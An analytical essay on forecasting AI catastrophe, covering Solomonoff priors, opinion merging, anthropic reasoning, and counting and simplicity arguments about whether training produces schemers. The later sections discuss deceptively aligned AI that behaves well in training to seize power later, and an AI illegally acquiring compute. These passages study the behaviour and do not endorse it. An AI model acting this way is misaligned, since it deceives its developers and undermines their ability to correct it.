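If Ada makes the same concession to Ben's prior, each prior becomes absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and both should expect their opinions to merge. But their new priors are still computable, so there are computable sequences that both rule out. Neth considers a repair of this kind, accepting only approximations that rule out the same things. He objects that everyone would then be assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, an assumption Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. The repair also can't cover every possible rival, because a computable prior that gave some weight to every computable prior would rule out no computable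 sequence, which Putnam's argument shows to be impossible.

So the dilemma weakens the claim that a usable prior can be universal more than it weakens the hope that two particular forecasters will agree. As Neth says, the dilemma does not trouble subjectivists. Savage wrote that his theory could not guarantee agreement even among honest people who communicate freely, and that this did not distress him.

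### Approximations as tools

A defender of the universal prior might say that her real prior is the uncomputable one and that she uses approximations only to estimate it, so two approximations can disagree without her having two priors. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but he doubts that a person or a machine can have an uncomputable prior, since physical systems seem able to represent and act on only computable ones.

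Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds a reason for doubt. A forecaster who refines an approximation to the universal prior must eventually stop and make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when she stops, then the rule and the approximation together form a computable method, and no computable method can learn every computable pattern. If no computable rule determines this, a computer cannot carry out her method, and it is hard to see how she could use the universal prior in practice.

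*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) still uses the approximation reply, describing the universal prior as uncomputable but open to better and better approximation by computable functions. This is true, and it is compatible with everything Neth says. Each approximation is a computable prior with its own blind spots, which all disappear only in the limit, and no one reaches that limit.

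### No date for agreement

Even where merging is certain, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem puts no limit on how long it takes. In the example of the daily accidents, Ada expects the run to last five days on average, counting the day that ends it. If she instead gave another accident a 99.99% chance each morning, she would expect the run to last 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, and her prior would still meet the theorem's condition.

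The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out, Neth reports, that convergence in the long run does not remove worries about subjectivity in the short run. After seeing any finite number of green emeralds, someone whose prior favours grue can still expect the next one to be blue, and the theorem gives no reason to call her unreasonable. Neth agrees, and grants only for the sake of argument that long-run convergence is valuable.

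The speed of convergence can be calculated in special cases, but it depends on the priors. Fred treated every proportion of white balls in the urn as equally likely, while Scott started as though he had already seen 1,000 balls, half of them white. If 4/7 of the balls they draw are white, their forecasts come within one percentage point of each other after about 6,100 draws. If Scott had started as though he had seen a million balls, it would take about 6.1 million draws. For any number of draws, Scott could have started with a prior that would still leave him more than a point away from Fred, though all such priors eventually merge with Fred's.

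For universal priors, Hutter and Muchnik give a bound on the number of large disagreements. They measure the distance between two predictions, p and q, as

distance = (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))²

By this measure, 20% and 1% are about 0.13 apart. Suppose Ben's prior gives every event at least w times the probability that Ada's does. Ada should then expect at most ln(1/w) / d predictions on which they are at least a distance d apart. If Ben's machine can run her programs with an interpreter of 100 characters, or 800 bits, w is 2^(−800), and she should expect at most about 4,200 predictions on which they differ at least as much as 20% and 1% do. Under her prior, the chance of more than about 4,400 such predictions is below one in 20,000.

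Ada and Ben may agree much sooner, since this is only an upper limit. But someone who makes one forecast a year will make about 75 before the end of 2100, and the limit allows the two of them to be that far apart on every one. The limit also covers only predictions of the next observation, and it does not identify which of those predictions they will disagree about.

If Ada and Ben agree about the likelihood ratios, how quickly their forecasts converge depends on how strongly the evidence favours one side. They need 13.2 bits in favour of catastrophe to come within a percentage point of each other. At one bit a year this takes about 13 years, and at a tenth of a bit a year it takes 132. Evidence that is about equally likely in catastrophic and safe futures would take longer still.

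Their dispute about this century will end by 2100, because any survivors will then know whether there was a catastrophe. This counts as merging under the theorem, but it comes too late for anyone who had to act on one of the two forecasts.

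## Forecasts of unprecedented events when the evidence does not separate the hypotheses

Most of what Ada and Ben observe before 2100 may be about as probable in catastrophic futures as in safe ones. Such evidence is screened, meaning that it barely changes the odds between the two. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nearly all evidence about AI catastrophe is of this kind, so a forecast mainly reflects the forecaster's worldview. The author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give it roughly the same value on the available evidence, and argues that the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical.

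### From worldview to forecast

The argument treats a worldview as a reference machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality". One hypothetical machine has Yudkowsky's concepts built in, and another has Bostrom's. On the first, a short program might describe a future in which an AI system deceives its makers and causes a disaster. On the second, that future might need a long program, while a future in which institutions keep AI under control might need only a short one. Changing machines would then reverse which future is simpler and therefore gets the higher prior.

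The next premise is that history so far fits both kinds of future equally well. If both worldviews predicted a safe year, another year without a disaster has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds between them. The forecast then depends on the prior, which depends on the forecaster's worldview.

The author contrasts this with an asteroid that might hit the Earth. No one has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but astronomers agree about gravity and can measure the asteroid's position. Suppose Ada gives a collision a 20% probability and Ben gives it 1%, and a new measurement is a hundred times as probable if the asteroid will miss as it is if the asteroid will hit. Ada's credence falls to 0.25% and Ben's to 0.01%, and further measurements will settle whether it will hit. So an unprecedented event has a non-canonical probability only if observations also fail to separate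 the hypotheses.

### Two groups of models

According to the post, averaging over many models of the future may not protect a forecast from this problem. Spreading credence this way should keep any single strange model from dominating, but a change of worldview can shift the weight of whole groups of models at once.

Suppose the models fall into two groups, one that gives catastrophe a probability of 50% and one that gives it 1%. Consider two more invented forecasters, Dana and Emil. Dana's worldview favours the high-risk group by 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1, so her forecast is 8/9 × 50% + 1/9 × 1%, or 44.6%. Emil's worldview favours the low-risk group by 3 bits, so his forecast is 6.4%. Now suppose they share 6 bits of evidence for the low-risk group.

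| | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 44.6% | 6.4% |
| After 6 bits for the low-risk group | 6.4% | 1.1% |

Dana ends with the odds Emil started with. Their odds between the two groups are still 6 bits apart, but the gap between their forecasts has shrunk from 38 percentage points to about 5, because Emil was already close to the 1% that the low-risk models give. Six bits is a likelihood ratio of 64, which is a modest amount of evidence in many sciences. The argument depends on forecasters of AI catastrophe getting less evidence than that.

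If each of them favours a different group by *d* bits and all the evidence is screened, the gap between their forecasts is

gap = (50% − 1%) × (2^d − 1) / (2^d + 1)

This difference is 38 percentage points at 3 bits and 48.9 at 10 bits, which is almost the whole distance between the two groups. The author proves a lower limit of this form, with allowances for a little unscreened evidence and for models outside both groups. But the theorem assumes that the two worldviews favour opposite groups. If Emil had also favoured the high-risk group, by only 1 bit, his forecast would have been 33.7%, about 11 points below Dana's.

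### Are worldviews reference machines?

The author expects the real gaps to be large because a program that translated between such different sets of concepts would be very long. But by the invariance theorem, the program's length is only an upper bound on the gap, which may be much smaller or zero. The author also argues that because the gap is bounded, we shouldn't conclude that any forecast is as good as any other, but a bound of hundreds of bits rules out almost nothing. The 3 bits for Dana and Emil are an assumption, and nobody has measured the equivalent for any real pair of worldviews.

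In a footnote, the author says the post does not claim that people use Solomonoff's method in their heads. The author argues that if even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not overcome its prior, people with cruder methods could not either. This follows only if people start as far apart as the two imagined machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky speak the same language, accept the same physics and have read many of the same arguments. Each can also learn the other's concepts, which may make it easy to describe a future that was once hard to describe.

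Their dispute is also a poor example of two worldviews giving different probabilities because, as the author acknowledges, Bostrom does not argue for a particular probability of catastrophe. He takes the probability as an input and works out the best policy for values from 1% to 99%. He and Yudkowsky may disagree about how to make the decision even where they agree about the risk.

A looser version of the premise is more plausible. People find some futures easier to imagine and describe than others, and they may give those futures higher prior probabilities. But this is a claim about psychology, and the author wanted an argument that would also apply to ideal reasoners. Supporting this claim would require studying how real forecasters think, and theorems about program length would not help.

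### Does history fit both futures equally well?

A commenter on the post imagined a planet that no meteor had ever struck, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading towards them. They could use physics and geology to work out what would happen. The commenter thought people could reason about AI in the same way, because the everyday world provides plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, which people who argue about AI catastrophe constantly appeal to. An ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligent AI and see how they fared.

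The author accepted the meteor example because the inhabitants know how meteors work, but replied that for AI the mechanism itself is in dispute. Even a lot of data is no use unless the hypotheses predict it differently. The author also argued that successful models are modular, so a forecaster can take the best available account of the present and add either outcome to it. Both combinations would then predict everything observed so far equally well. Simulation would not help, because an ideal reasoner does not know the true laws of the world and has to average over all the laws that fit the data.

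The reply is correct about any two models that predict the same data. But a forecast can be freely attached to an account of the present only if that account does not already imply what happens next. If a detailed theory of how AI systems learn implied that a certain kind of training produces obedient systems, someone who accepted the theory but still predicted disobedience would need to add an exception. On most machines this would take extra bits, just as "blue from tomorrow" does for emeralds. An ideal reasoner could work out all such implications, so the commenter's objection is strongest for ideal reasoners, the case the author chose to discuss.

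Human forecasters cannot work out most of the consequences of the theories they accept. Two people may accept the same physics and economics but disagree about AI because neither can calculate what follows. To them, the evidence seems not to separate their hypotheses, although it might settle the question for a better reasoner. Their disagreement would then come partly from unfinished reasoning, and further thought could reduce it even without new observations.

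### What a safe year is worth

Whether a record of safety is screened depends on when the danger would arise under each hypothesis. Suppose catastrophe has a 1% chance every year under one hypothesis and no chance under a second. A safe year then has a probability of 99% under the first and 100% under the second, so each safe year adds log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, of evidence for the second. The next table shows how the bits add up for different hazards.

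| Hypothesis, compared with no danger | 10 safe years | 75 safe years | 1,000 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.5 bits | 11.4 bits | 152 bits |
| 1% a year | 0.14 bits | 1.1 bits | 14.5 bits |
| 0.1% a year | 0.01 bits | 0.1 bits | 1.4 bits |
| No danger until AI passes a threshold it has not yet reached | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The author writes that priors would never wash out, even after a thousand years of safe AI. This is wrong for the hypothesis of a constant 1% hazard a year, because those years would provide 14.5 bits of evidence, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 23,000 to 1 against it. The claim is right for the hypothesis in the last row. Many people who worry about AI hold a hypothesis of that kind, expecting little danger from weak systems and a great deal from systems that surpass people. For them, the safe years before that point are screened evidence,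 but other observations, such as how well engineers control each new generation of systems, need not be.

A safe record also provides little evidence before a deadline. Dana's and Emil's high-risk models give the century a 50% chance of passing without a catastrophe, and the low-risk models give it 99%. Even on the last day of 2100, survival would provide only log₂(0.99/0.50), or just under 1 bit, of evidence for the low-risk group. If the 6 bits in the earlier calculation arrive by then, at least 5 must come from something other than the absence of a catastrophe.

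### Survivors can observe only survival

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raise an older objection to counting safe years at all. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, they argue that we cannot infer from Earth's long survival that Earth-destroying events are rare, because observers always find themselves in places that escaped destruction. If survivors would see a safe record whatever the hazard, the record seems to carry no information about the hazard.

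Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tried to measure how much this matters. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). They assumed that humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years, which is about a million times less probable at an annual extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 than at 1 in 100 million. They then allowed for the time our ancestors needed before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, this raised the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of 2, however slowly such observers tend to appear. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few lineages that produced observers would mostly have done so quickly, and those observers would see a short past. The bias became severe only if observers needed a nearly fixed and very long time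 to develop, which they found implausible.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed even then. He compares the objection to the case of a fisherwoman whose net has six-inch holes. Her failure to catch small fish is weak evidence about whether the pond has any. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, its large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so she has to consider her total evidence, including how she came to have such a net. Likewise, humanity's long survival is evidence of a low hazard.

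Thomas's main example concerns volcanic eruptions that each have some chance of ending all life. Suppose an eruption is fatal nine times out of ten, and survivors find that one occurred in the last 11 periods. They should take the observed rate of 1/11 at face value, as a Martian watching from a safe distance would. If the true chance of an eruption were 1/2 per period, survivors would also typically find about one in 11, because histories with more eruptions usually leave no survivors. This does not justify multiplying the observed rate by 5.5, because a chance of 1/2 also makes survival very improbable. The probability of exactly one eruption in 11 periods, with life surviving it, is 11 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^10 × 0.1, where *p* is the chance of an eruption per period. This is about 72 times as high for *p* = 1/11 as for *p* = 1/2.

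Thomas expects some readers to dispute setting one's credences by the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist. If he is right to do so, survivors should weigh safe years exactly as the table shows. Either way, the long record of human survival concerns natural hazards. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, it offers no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face, and AI is one of those.

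### One event, two directions

According to the post, even unscreened evidence may also fail to bring people closer to agreement. Suppose a company releases an AI system that finds many unknown security flaws in other people's software. People with one worldview would raise their estimate of the risk because they think AI's abilities are growing faster than humans' ability to control it, while people with the other would lower theirs because they expect the warning to prompt governments to act.

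Both reactions can be consistent with Bayes' rule, as they were when Ada and Ben read the warning sign in opposite ways. But the rule also requires a person's current credence to equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is. So if finding the flaws would raise her forecast, not finding them must lower it.

Suppose Ada thinks the system has a 60% chance of finding the flaws if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't, while Ben thinks the chances are 30% and 60%, respectively.

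| | Before | Flaws found | No flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Ben | 1% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Ben may treat the discovery as good news only if he would treat a failure to find flaws as bad news. If he plans to lower his forecast in both cases, a bookmaker could exploit him. Asking both forecasters to write down their likelihoods beforehand would expose this mistake. It would also show them what to check next, which is whether governments act after a warning, since Ben's reading depends on their doing so.

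The author models a long series of disputed events as a random walk, in which each event widens or narrows the gap between two people by a fixed number of bits. Suppose they start 5 bits apart and each event changes the gap by 1 bit. If 60% of events narrow it, they will agree after 25 events on average, and if only 51% do, after 250. If most events widen the gap, they may never agree. In a walk like this, the average delay grows in inverse proportion to the difference between the shares of events that narrow and widen the gap, not superexponentially as the author claims.

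The model also takes as given the share of events that widen the gap. If the conditions of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem hold, neither person can expect the gap to keep growing forever. The author notes that the theorem doesn't cover people who give zero probability to each other's mechanisms. For everyone else, the random walk describes how the gap might change for a while, which could still be longer than the time a government has.

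### Catastrophes that no finite record can settle

The argument so far has assumed that everyone means the same event. The author's second objection concerns definitions such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential". Such a loss has occurred if there is some time after which humanity never recovers. However long people have waited, recovery might come the next day, so no finite record could confirm the loss.

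To estimate the probability by simulation, a forecaster would run many futures, stop each at some point and count it as a loss or not. The post proves that every computable rule for classifying futures this way gets some of them wrong. However the rule classifies a finite stretch, another program can reproduce that stretch and then add the opposite ending. This program is not much longer than the rule, so the universal prior gives it some weight. Ignoring a constant factor, the rule's probability of error is at least 2^(−n), where *n* is its length in bits. The author also proves that a rule which correctly classifies every future with a program of up to *n* bits must contain roughly *n* bits of information that no computer could work out.

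These results rule out a perfect rule, but not a very good one. For a rule of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence of text, the minimum error is less than one in 10^300 before multiplying by the constant factor. The real error could be much larger, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. The author also conjectures that the best short rules on two different machines would disagree, but has not been able to prove it.

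An event can have a definite probability even if no finite record can settle whether it happens. Suppose a bag contains ten coins, three two-headed and seven fair, and someone draws one at random and tosses it forever. The probability that it always lands heads from some toss onwards is 30%, because a two-headed coin is certain to do this and a fair coin has probability zero of doing it. No finite run of heads would prove that this had happened, but we can calculate the probability from what we know about the coins. Nobody has comparable knowledge of humanity's far future, and that would be a problem even if the events being forecast were easy to check.

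The argument does not apply to human extinction by 2100, because a record up to 2100 is enough to determine whether anyone is still alive. Some cases might be hard to classify, such as a world with frozen embryos and no living people, but forecasters can decide in advance how to count them. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes a collapse lasting at least a million years, which would take a very long but finite time to check. When the commenter proposed simulating whole civilisations, the author asked how anyone would know whether a given arrangement of atoms was "doom", but to identify extinction, one would look for living people.

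A forecaster who cares about permanent loss can still give a separate probability for the part that people could check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the immediate severity of a catastrophe and its effect on humanity's future as different questions, and requires any probability to come with a defined event, setting and time span. Suppose Ada gives a specified catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and thinks humanity would fail to recover from half of such catastrophes. She also gives a 3% chance to a permanent loss of human control through gradual change, without such a catastrophe. Her total for permanent loss is 10% + 3%, or 13%. Observers in 2100 could check only whether the catastrophe had happened, but Ada and Ben can find out now whether they disagree about the chance of catastrophe or the chance of recovery.

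Greaves suggests an alternative: the best definition in terms of lost potential may be equivalent to one based on a fall in the expected value of the future. She doesn't claim that her argument for this is watertight. Whether an event counts would then depend on probabilities at the time, so nobody would have to wait forever to find out. But if Ada and Ben have different priors about recovery, they might classify the same event differently.

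### Precursors agreed in advance

The author proposes that rival forecasters find an observable event that both expect to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human direction. They would also need to agree beforehand on how the event should change their forecasts, because otherwise one side might treat it as a developing disaster and the other as a useful warning.

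*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* makes a related proposal for forecasting tournaments, which could track the probabilities of short-term events that might lead to a later catastrophe. People can score such forecasts within a few years, while debates about the long term tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. (The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked real forecasters to search for questions of this kind.)

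Suppose Dana and Emil agree that a precursor has a 40% chance of appearing within five years if the high-risk models are right, and a 5% chance if the low-risk models are. If it appears, Dana's forecast rises from 44.6% to 49.2% and Emil's from 6.4% to 25.5%. If it doesn't, hers falls to 41.9% and his to 4.6%. This evidence does separate the hypotheses, but one precursor leaves their forecasts far apart. If none appeared, it would take 13 independent precursors to bring the forecasts within one percentage point of each other. The author writes that agreed precursors let the evidence wash out differences in priors, but even then Dana's and Emil's odds between the two groups of models would still be 6 bits apart.

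The remedy has other limits. People who disagree about how AI works may also disagree about the 40% and the 5%, which only moves their dispute to an earlier event. A dangerous system might also act too quickly, or hide its actions too well, for anyone to see the precursor in time. Anyone certain that catastrophe could not come without a visible precursor would have to give it zero probability until one appeared, which few careful people would accept. Still, such an agreement takes little effort, and it prevents either side from deciding what a result means after seeing it.

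### Ranges in place of single numbers

If the evidence does not determine a single number, a forecaster might report a range. The econometrician Charles Manski has developed this idea under the name "partial identification". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that the method uses incomplete data to put bounds on a quantity, which requires weaker assumptions than a single estimate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people answer a survey and 40% of them say yes. If we assume the other 200 would have answered in the same proportions, the share for all 1,000 is 40%. Without any assumption about them, it lies between 32% and 52%.

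During the pandemic, Manski complained in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that people acknowledged the uncertainties in words but had not measured them credibly. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* describes economists in a position much like Dana's and Emil's. They disagree about how the economy works, so some of them must be wrong, yet each can hold beliefs that fit the data. Experiments can't easily resolve the disagreement, according to the paper, because large ones can be very costly and the results of small ones may not carry over to the whole economy. Laboratory tests of AI systems have a similar weakness if the systems people fear are much more capable than the ones they can safely test.

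For Dana and Emil, partial identification gives a range from 1% to 50%, whatever weights anyone puts on the two groups. This range still depends on the prior, although the author calls such ranges prior-free. Its bounds depend on which models the forecaster includes, and the post's formal definition includes those that hold most of the probability after updating on the evidence. Including every computable model that fits the record would widen the range to almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%. In the survey, the bounds come from counting the people who did not answer, but there is no comparable count of the ways the future might go.

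A forecaster can also treat the range as her state of belief, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. She keeps a set of probabilities and updates each one by conditionalization. If her set runs from Emil's forecast to Dana's, it starts at 6.4% to 44.6% and becomes 1.1% to 6.4% after the 6 bits of evidence. In a forum exchange, *arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, one participant proposes that the range should widen continuously as events become less like anything seen before. Another objects that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented questions. The first replies that this record shows only how precise forecasts can be in some fields, and that how to extend the result to superintelligent AI remains open.

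Ranges can make decisions harder. The £10 billion measure that halves the risk of a survivable disaster is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If the forecaster's range for that disaster is 6.4% to 44.6%, the measure is worthwhile at every probability in the range. If her range is 1.1% to 6.4%, it is worthwhile at some probabilities but not others, so she needs a further rule, such as planning for the worst probability in the range. People can disagree about that rule as much as they did about the prior. A very wide range may also never narrow. If it contains every probability strictly between 0 and 100%, it will still contain all of them after any finite amount of evidence, because some starting probabilities are always extreme enough to stay near 0 or 100%.

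Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends reporting how strong the evidence is on each side. He imagines a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. His "Belief" in a star is 1/6, because he knows of one star among six faces. Its "Plausibility" is 4/6, because one face has a star and three more might. The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance. He shows that worried forecasters who put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and sceptics who put it at 0.1% could have the same Belief in it, 0.05%. The worried group would then differ only in having much less evidence against catastrophe and admitting to more ignorance. This is only a possibility, because nobody has asked the forecasters, but two extra questions would be enough to test it.

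Combining such reports reintroduces the prior. Lohn considers two independent experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and admit no ignorance. One standard rule combines their forecasts into 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. He acknowledges that such differences are an important shortcoming, and that the new measures may be no more accurate than probabilities. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's forecast because the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a prior of 50%, so it treats both forecasts as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started at 1% and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would combine their forecasts into 81%.

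## Arguments about AI risk that rest on simplicity or on counting

A forecast of AI catastrophe often depends on what an AI system will end up trying to do when people train it to do what they want. Some writers answer with a prior over the goals a system might have, much as Solomonoff put a prior on the programs that might print the data. Engineers can repeat training, unlike the history of the world, so experiments can test some of these priors.

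### Many goals behind one behaviour

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps that tend to improve its score on a set of tasks. The score depends only on what the system does, not on why it does it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers a system that does well in training in order to help itself or other AI systems gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer, and others call it "deceptively aligned". He put the probability that training would produce one at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods on varied, long tasks and that the resulting system is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own training.

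The counting argument for expecting schemers is that far more goals lead to a high score in training through scheming than in any other way. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming must want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because each of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins for now. If nothing else favours one goal over another, training will therefore probably produce a schemer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general pattern: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

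Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument, which treats every high-scoring system as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If a town has only Chinese and Mexican restaurants, with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, while counting cuisines gives 50%. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and training may similarly be more likely to produce one kind of system.

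Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the "hazy counting argument". He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. He admits the argument is unprincipled, and suspects he may find it convincing partly because people around him take it seriously.

### Numbers against lengths

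In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers two possibilities for how training works. In one, different training runs can produce very different systems. In the other, they converge on much the same system, so one can predict the result by comparing finished systems.

Carlsmith reports that, for the second picture, Hubinger adds up the complexity of a system's world model, its method of choosing actions and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and other systems. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a system that wants what its developers want may need a complicated one. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of the case, adds that schemers would be slower and use more computing power, and calls Hubinger's claims somewhat speculative.

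A goal's length and the number of goals like it can also have opposite effects on the probability of scheming. Suppose that, among goals that earn a high score, there are 2^10, or 1,024, schemer goals for each non-schemer goal, but each schemer goal takes 6 more bits to write down. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior, as it does for programs under the universal prior, each schemer goal has 1/64 of the weight of a non-schemer goal. Together, the schemer goals have 1,024/64, or 16, times the weight of the others, which is 10 − 6, or 4, bits in log-odds.

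| Extra bits for each schemer goal | Schemer goals' weight relative to the others | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 16 | 94% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 17 | 1/128 | 0.8% |

The last two rows are close to Ada's and Ben's forecasts of catastrophe, and they differ by only five bits per goal.

Carlsmith makes a similar calculation about training. Suppose there are 2^100 times as many schemer goals as other goals, but each step of training can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Then 100 steps' worth of selection against schemers would offset their greater number, and he gathers that a large training run may have more than a million steps. This helps only if training favors other systems over schemers. He thinks it may, because schemers have to do extra reasoning about when and why to behave well, and he guesses that this hurts them more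 in training than a simpler goal would help.

### What to count, and in which language

The factor of 16 makes sense only if there is a definite way to count goals. "Make paperclips" could count as one goal, or as a million goals with slightly different instructions about colour and size. Splitting it this way would add about 20 bits to the schemers' side without changing anything about training. Carlsmith notes that the set of possible goals seems infinite, so the argument needs a rule for weighting groups of goals.

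One could count parameter settings instead, since a real computer can store only finitely many, but such a count already favours shorter goals. Suppose 20 bits specify a whole system, and any bits that the goal does not use can take any value. A 6-bit goal leaves 14 bits free, so 2^14 settings produce it, while a 12-bit goal leaves 8 free, so only 2^8 do. The shorter goal has 64 times as many settings, which matches the penalty for 6 extra bits. Penalising length as well would therefore count it twice. If schemers had 2^10 times as many *settings* as other systems, the factor in their favour would be 1,024 instead of 16.

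The number of extra bits also depends on the language. If schemer goals take 6 extra bits in one programming language and 12 in another, the odds of a schemer fall from 16:1 in the first to 1:4 in the second. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a system's algorithm when rewritten in a language like Python. Carlsmith prefers to ask how many of its own parameters the network uses, which avoids choosing a language. A network and its training method are real things, and repeated training could reveal how often they produce a given kind of system, whatever reference machines Ada and Ben prefer. Forecasters of human history have no comparable way to avoid choosing a language.

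Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal would save. A capable system needs concepts such as honesty to understand the world, whether or not it cares about them, so the only extra parameters are those that mark one of its concepts as the goal. If it has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out a typical one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters in a network with a trillion, or one part in 20 billion.

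This 50-bit saving is negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses. But if training chose goals with probabilities proportional to 2^(−length), the saving would make a schemer's goal about 10^15 times as likely as a goal 50 bits longer. The simplicity argument therefore depends at least as much on how strongly training favors each bit saved as on how many bits a schemer saves.

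### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that trained networks nearly always overfit, meaning that they learn their training examples but fail on new ones. Counting leads to this conclusion because far more functions overfit than generalise.

One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each remaining problem has 19,999 conceivable answers, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets nearly everything else wrong. The network generalised anyway. Networks can represent the bad functions too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The parameter values of these networks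 were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gave three different answers about van Fraassen's cubes. They also doubt that AI systems will have a separate component that holds a goal. They think a system learns many responses to particular situations, and people may then describe some of its behaviour as pursuing a goal. If so, training does not select a goal from a list of possible goals. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. That is 8.4 bits below Carlsmith's 25%, but his figure assumes a coherently goal-directed system and theirs does not, so part of the gap may exist because the two estimates answer different questions.

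In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others replied that a sound counting argument counts parameter settings rather than treating all functions as equally likely. Simple functions have more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks will generalise. One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", as the 20-bit example shows.

Another participant asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. A lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, its chance of heads is very probably close to 60%, even though most conceivable values are far from 60%. A defender answered that a weighted count is still a count, and that on any reasonable weighting most of the weight falls on goals people would not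 want. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and the number of bad goals does not establish it.

A different reply is that testing a network on new examples exposes overfitting but reveals little about scheming, because a capable schemer would also answer correctly. The commenter who made this point accepted that it applies only to systems capable of scheming, and that counting is negligible evidence about other systems.

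Belrose and Pope's objection defeats the strict counting argument, but it doesn't by itself support a probability of 0.1%. It removes a bad reason for a high probability but doesn't settle what the prior should be, and someone who started at even odds would need about 10 bits of evidence to get down to 0.1%. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some evidence, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what training does, but they don't work out how many bits it provides.

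### A simplicity bias that researchers measured

Chris Mingard and three colleagues measured the bias of small networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and computed Boolean functions of seven inputs. Such a function outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 128 combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes it completely, and there are 2^128 such functions.

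The researchers chose the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured the complexity, K, of each function's 128-bit string with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives a lower K to strings that repeat the same pieces.

The probability of a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. These effects cancelled, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. The calculation is the same as in the example with 2^10 goals and 6 extra bits, except that here the number of functions offsets their extra length. A slightly slower fall in probability would have upset this balance. If the probability had fallen only as 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex would together have had 2^10 times the weight.

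The team could also weaken the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution. They trained a strongly biased network and a weakly biased one on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased network made significantly fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the function they had to learn was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

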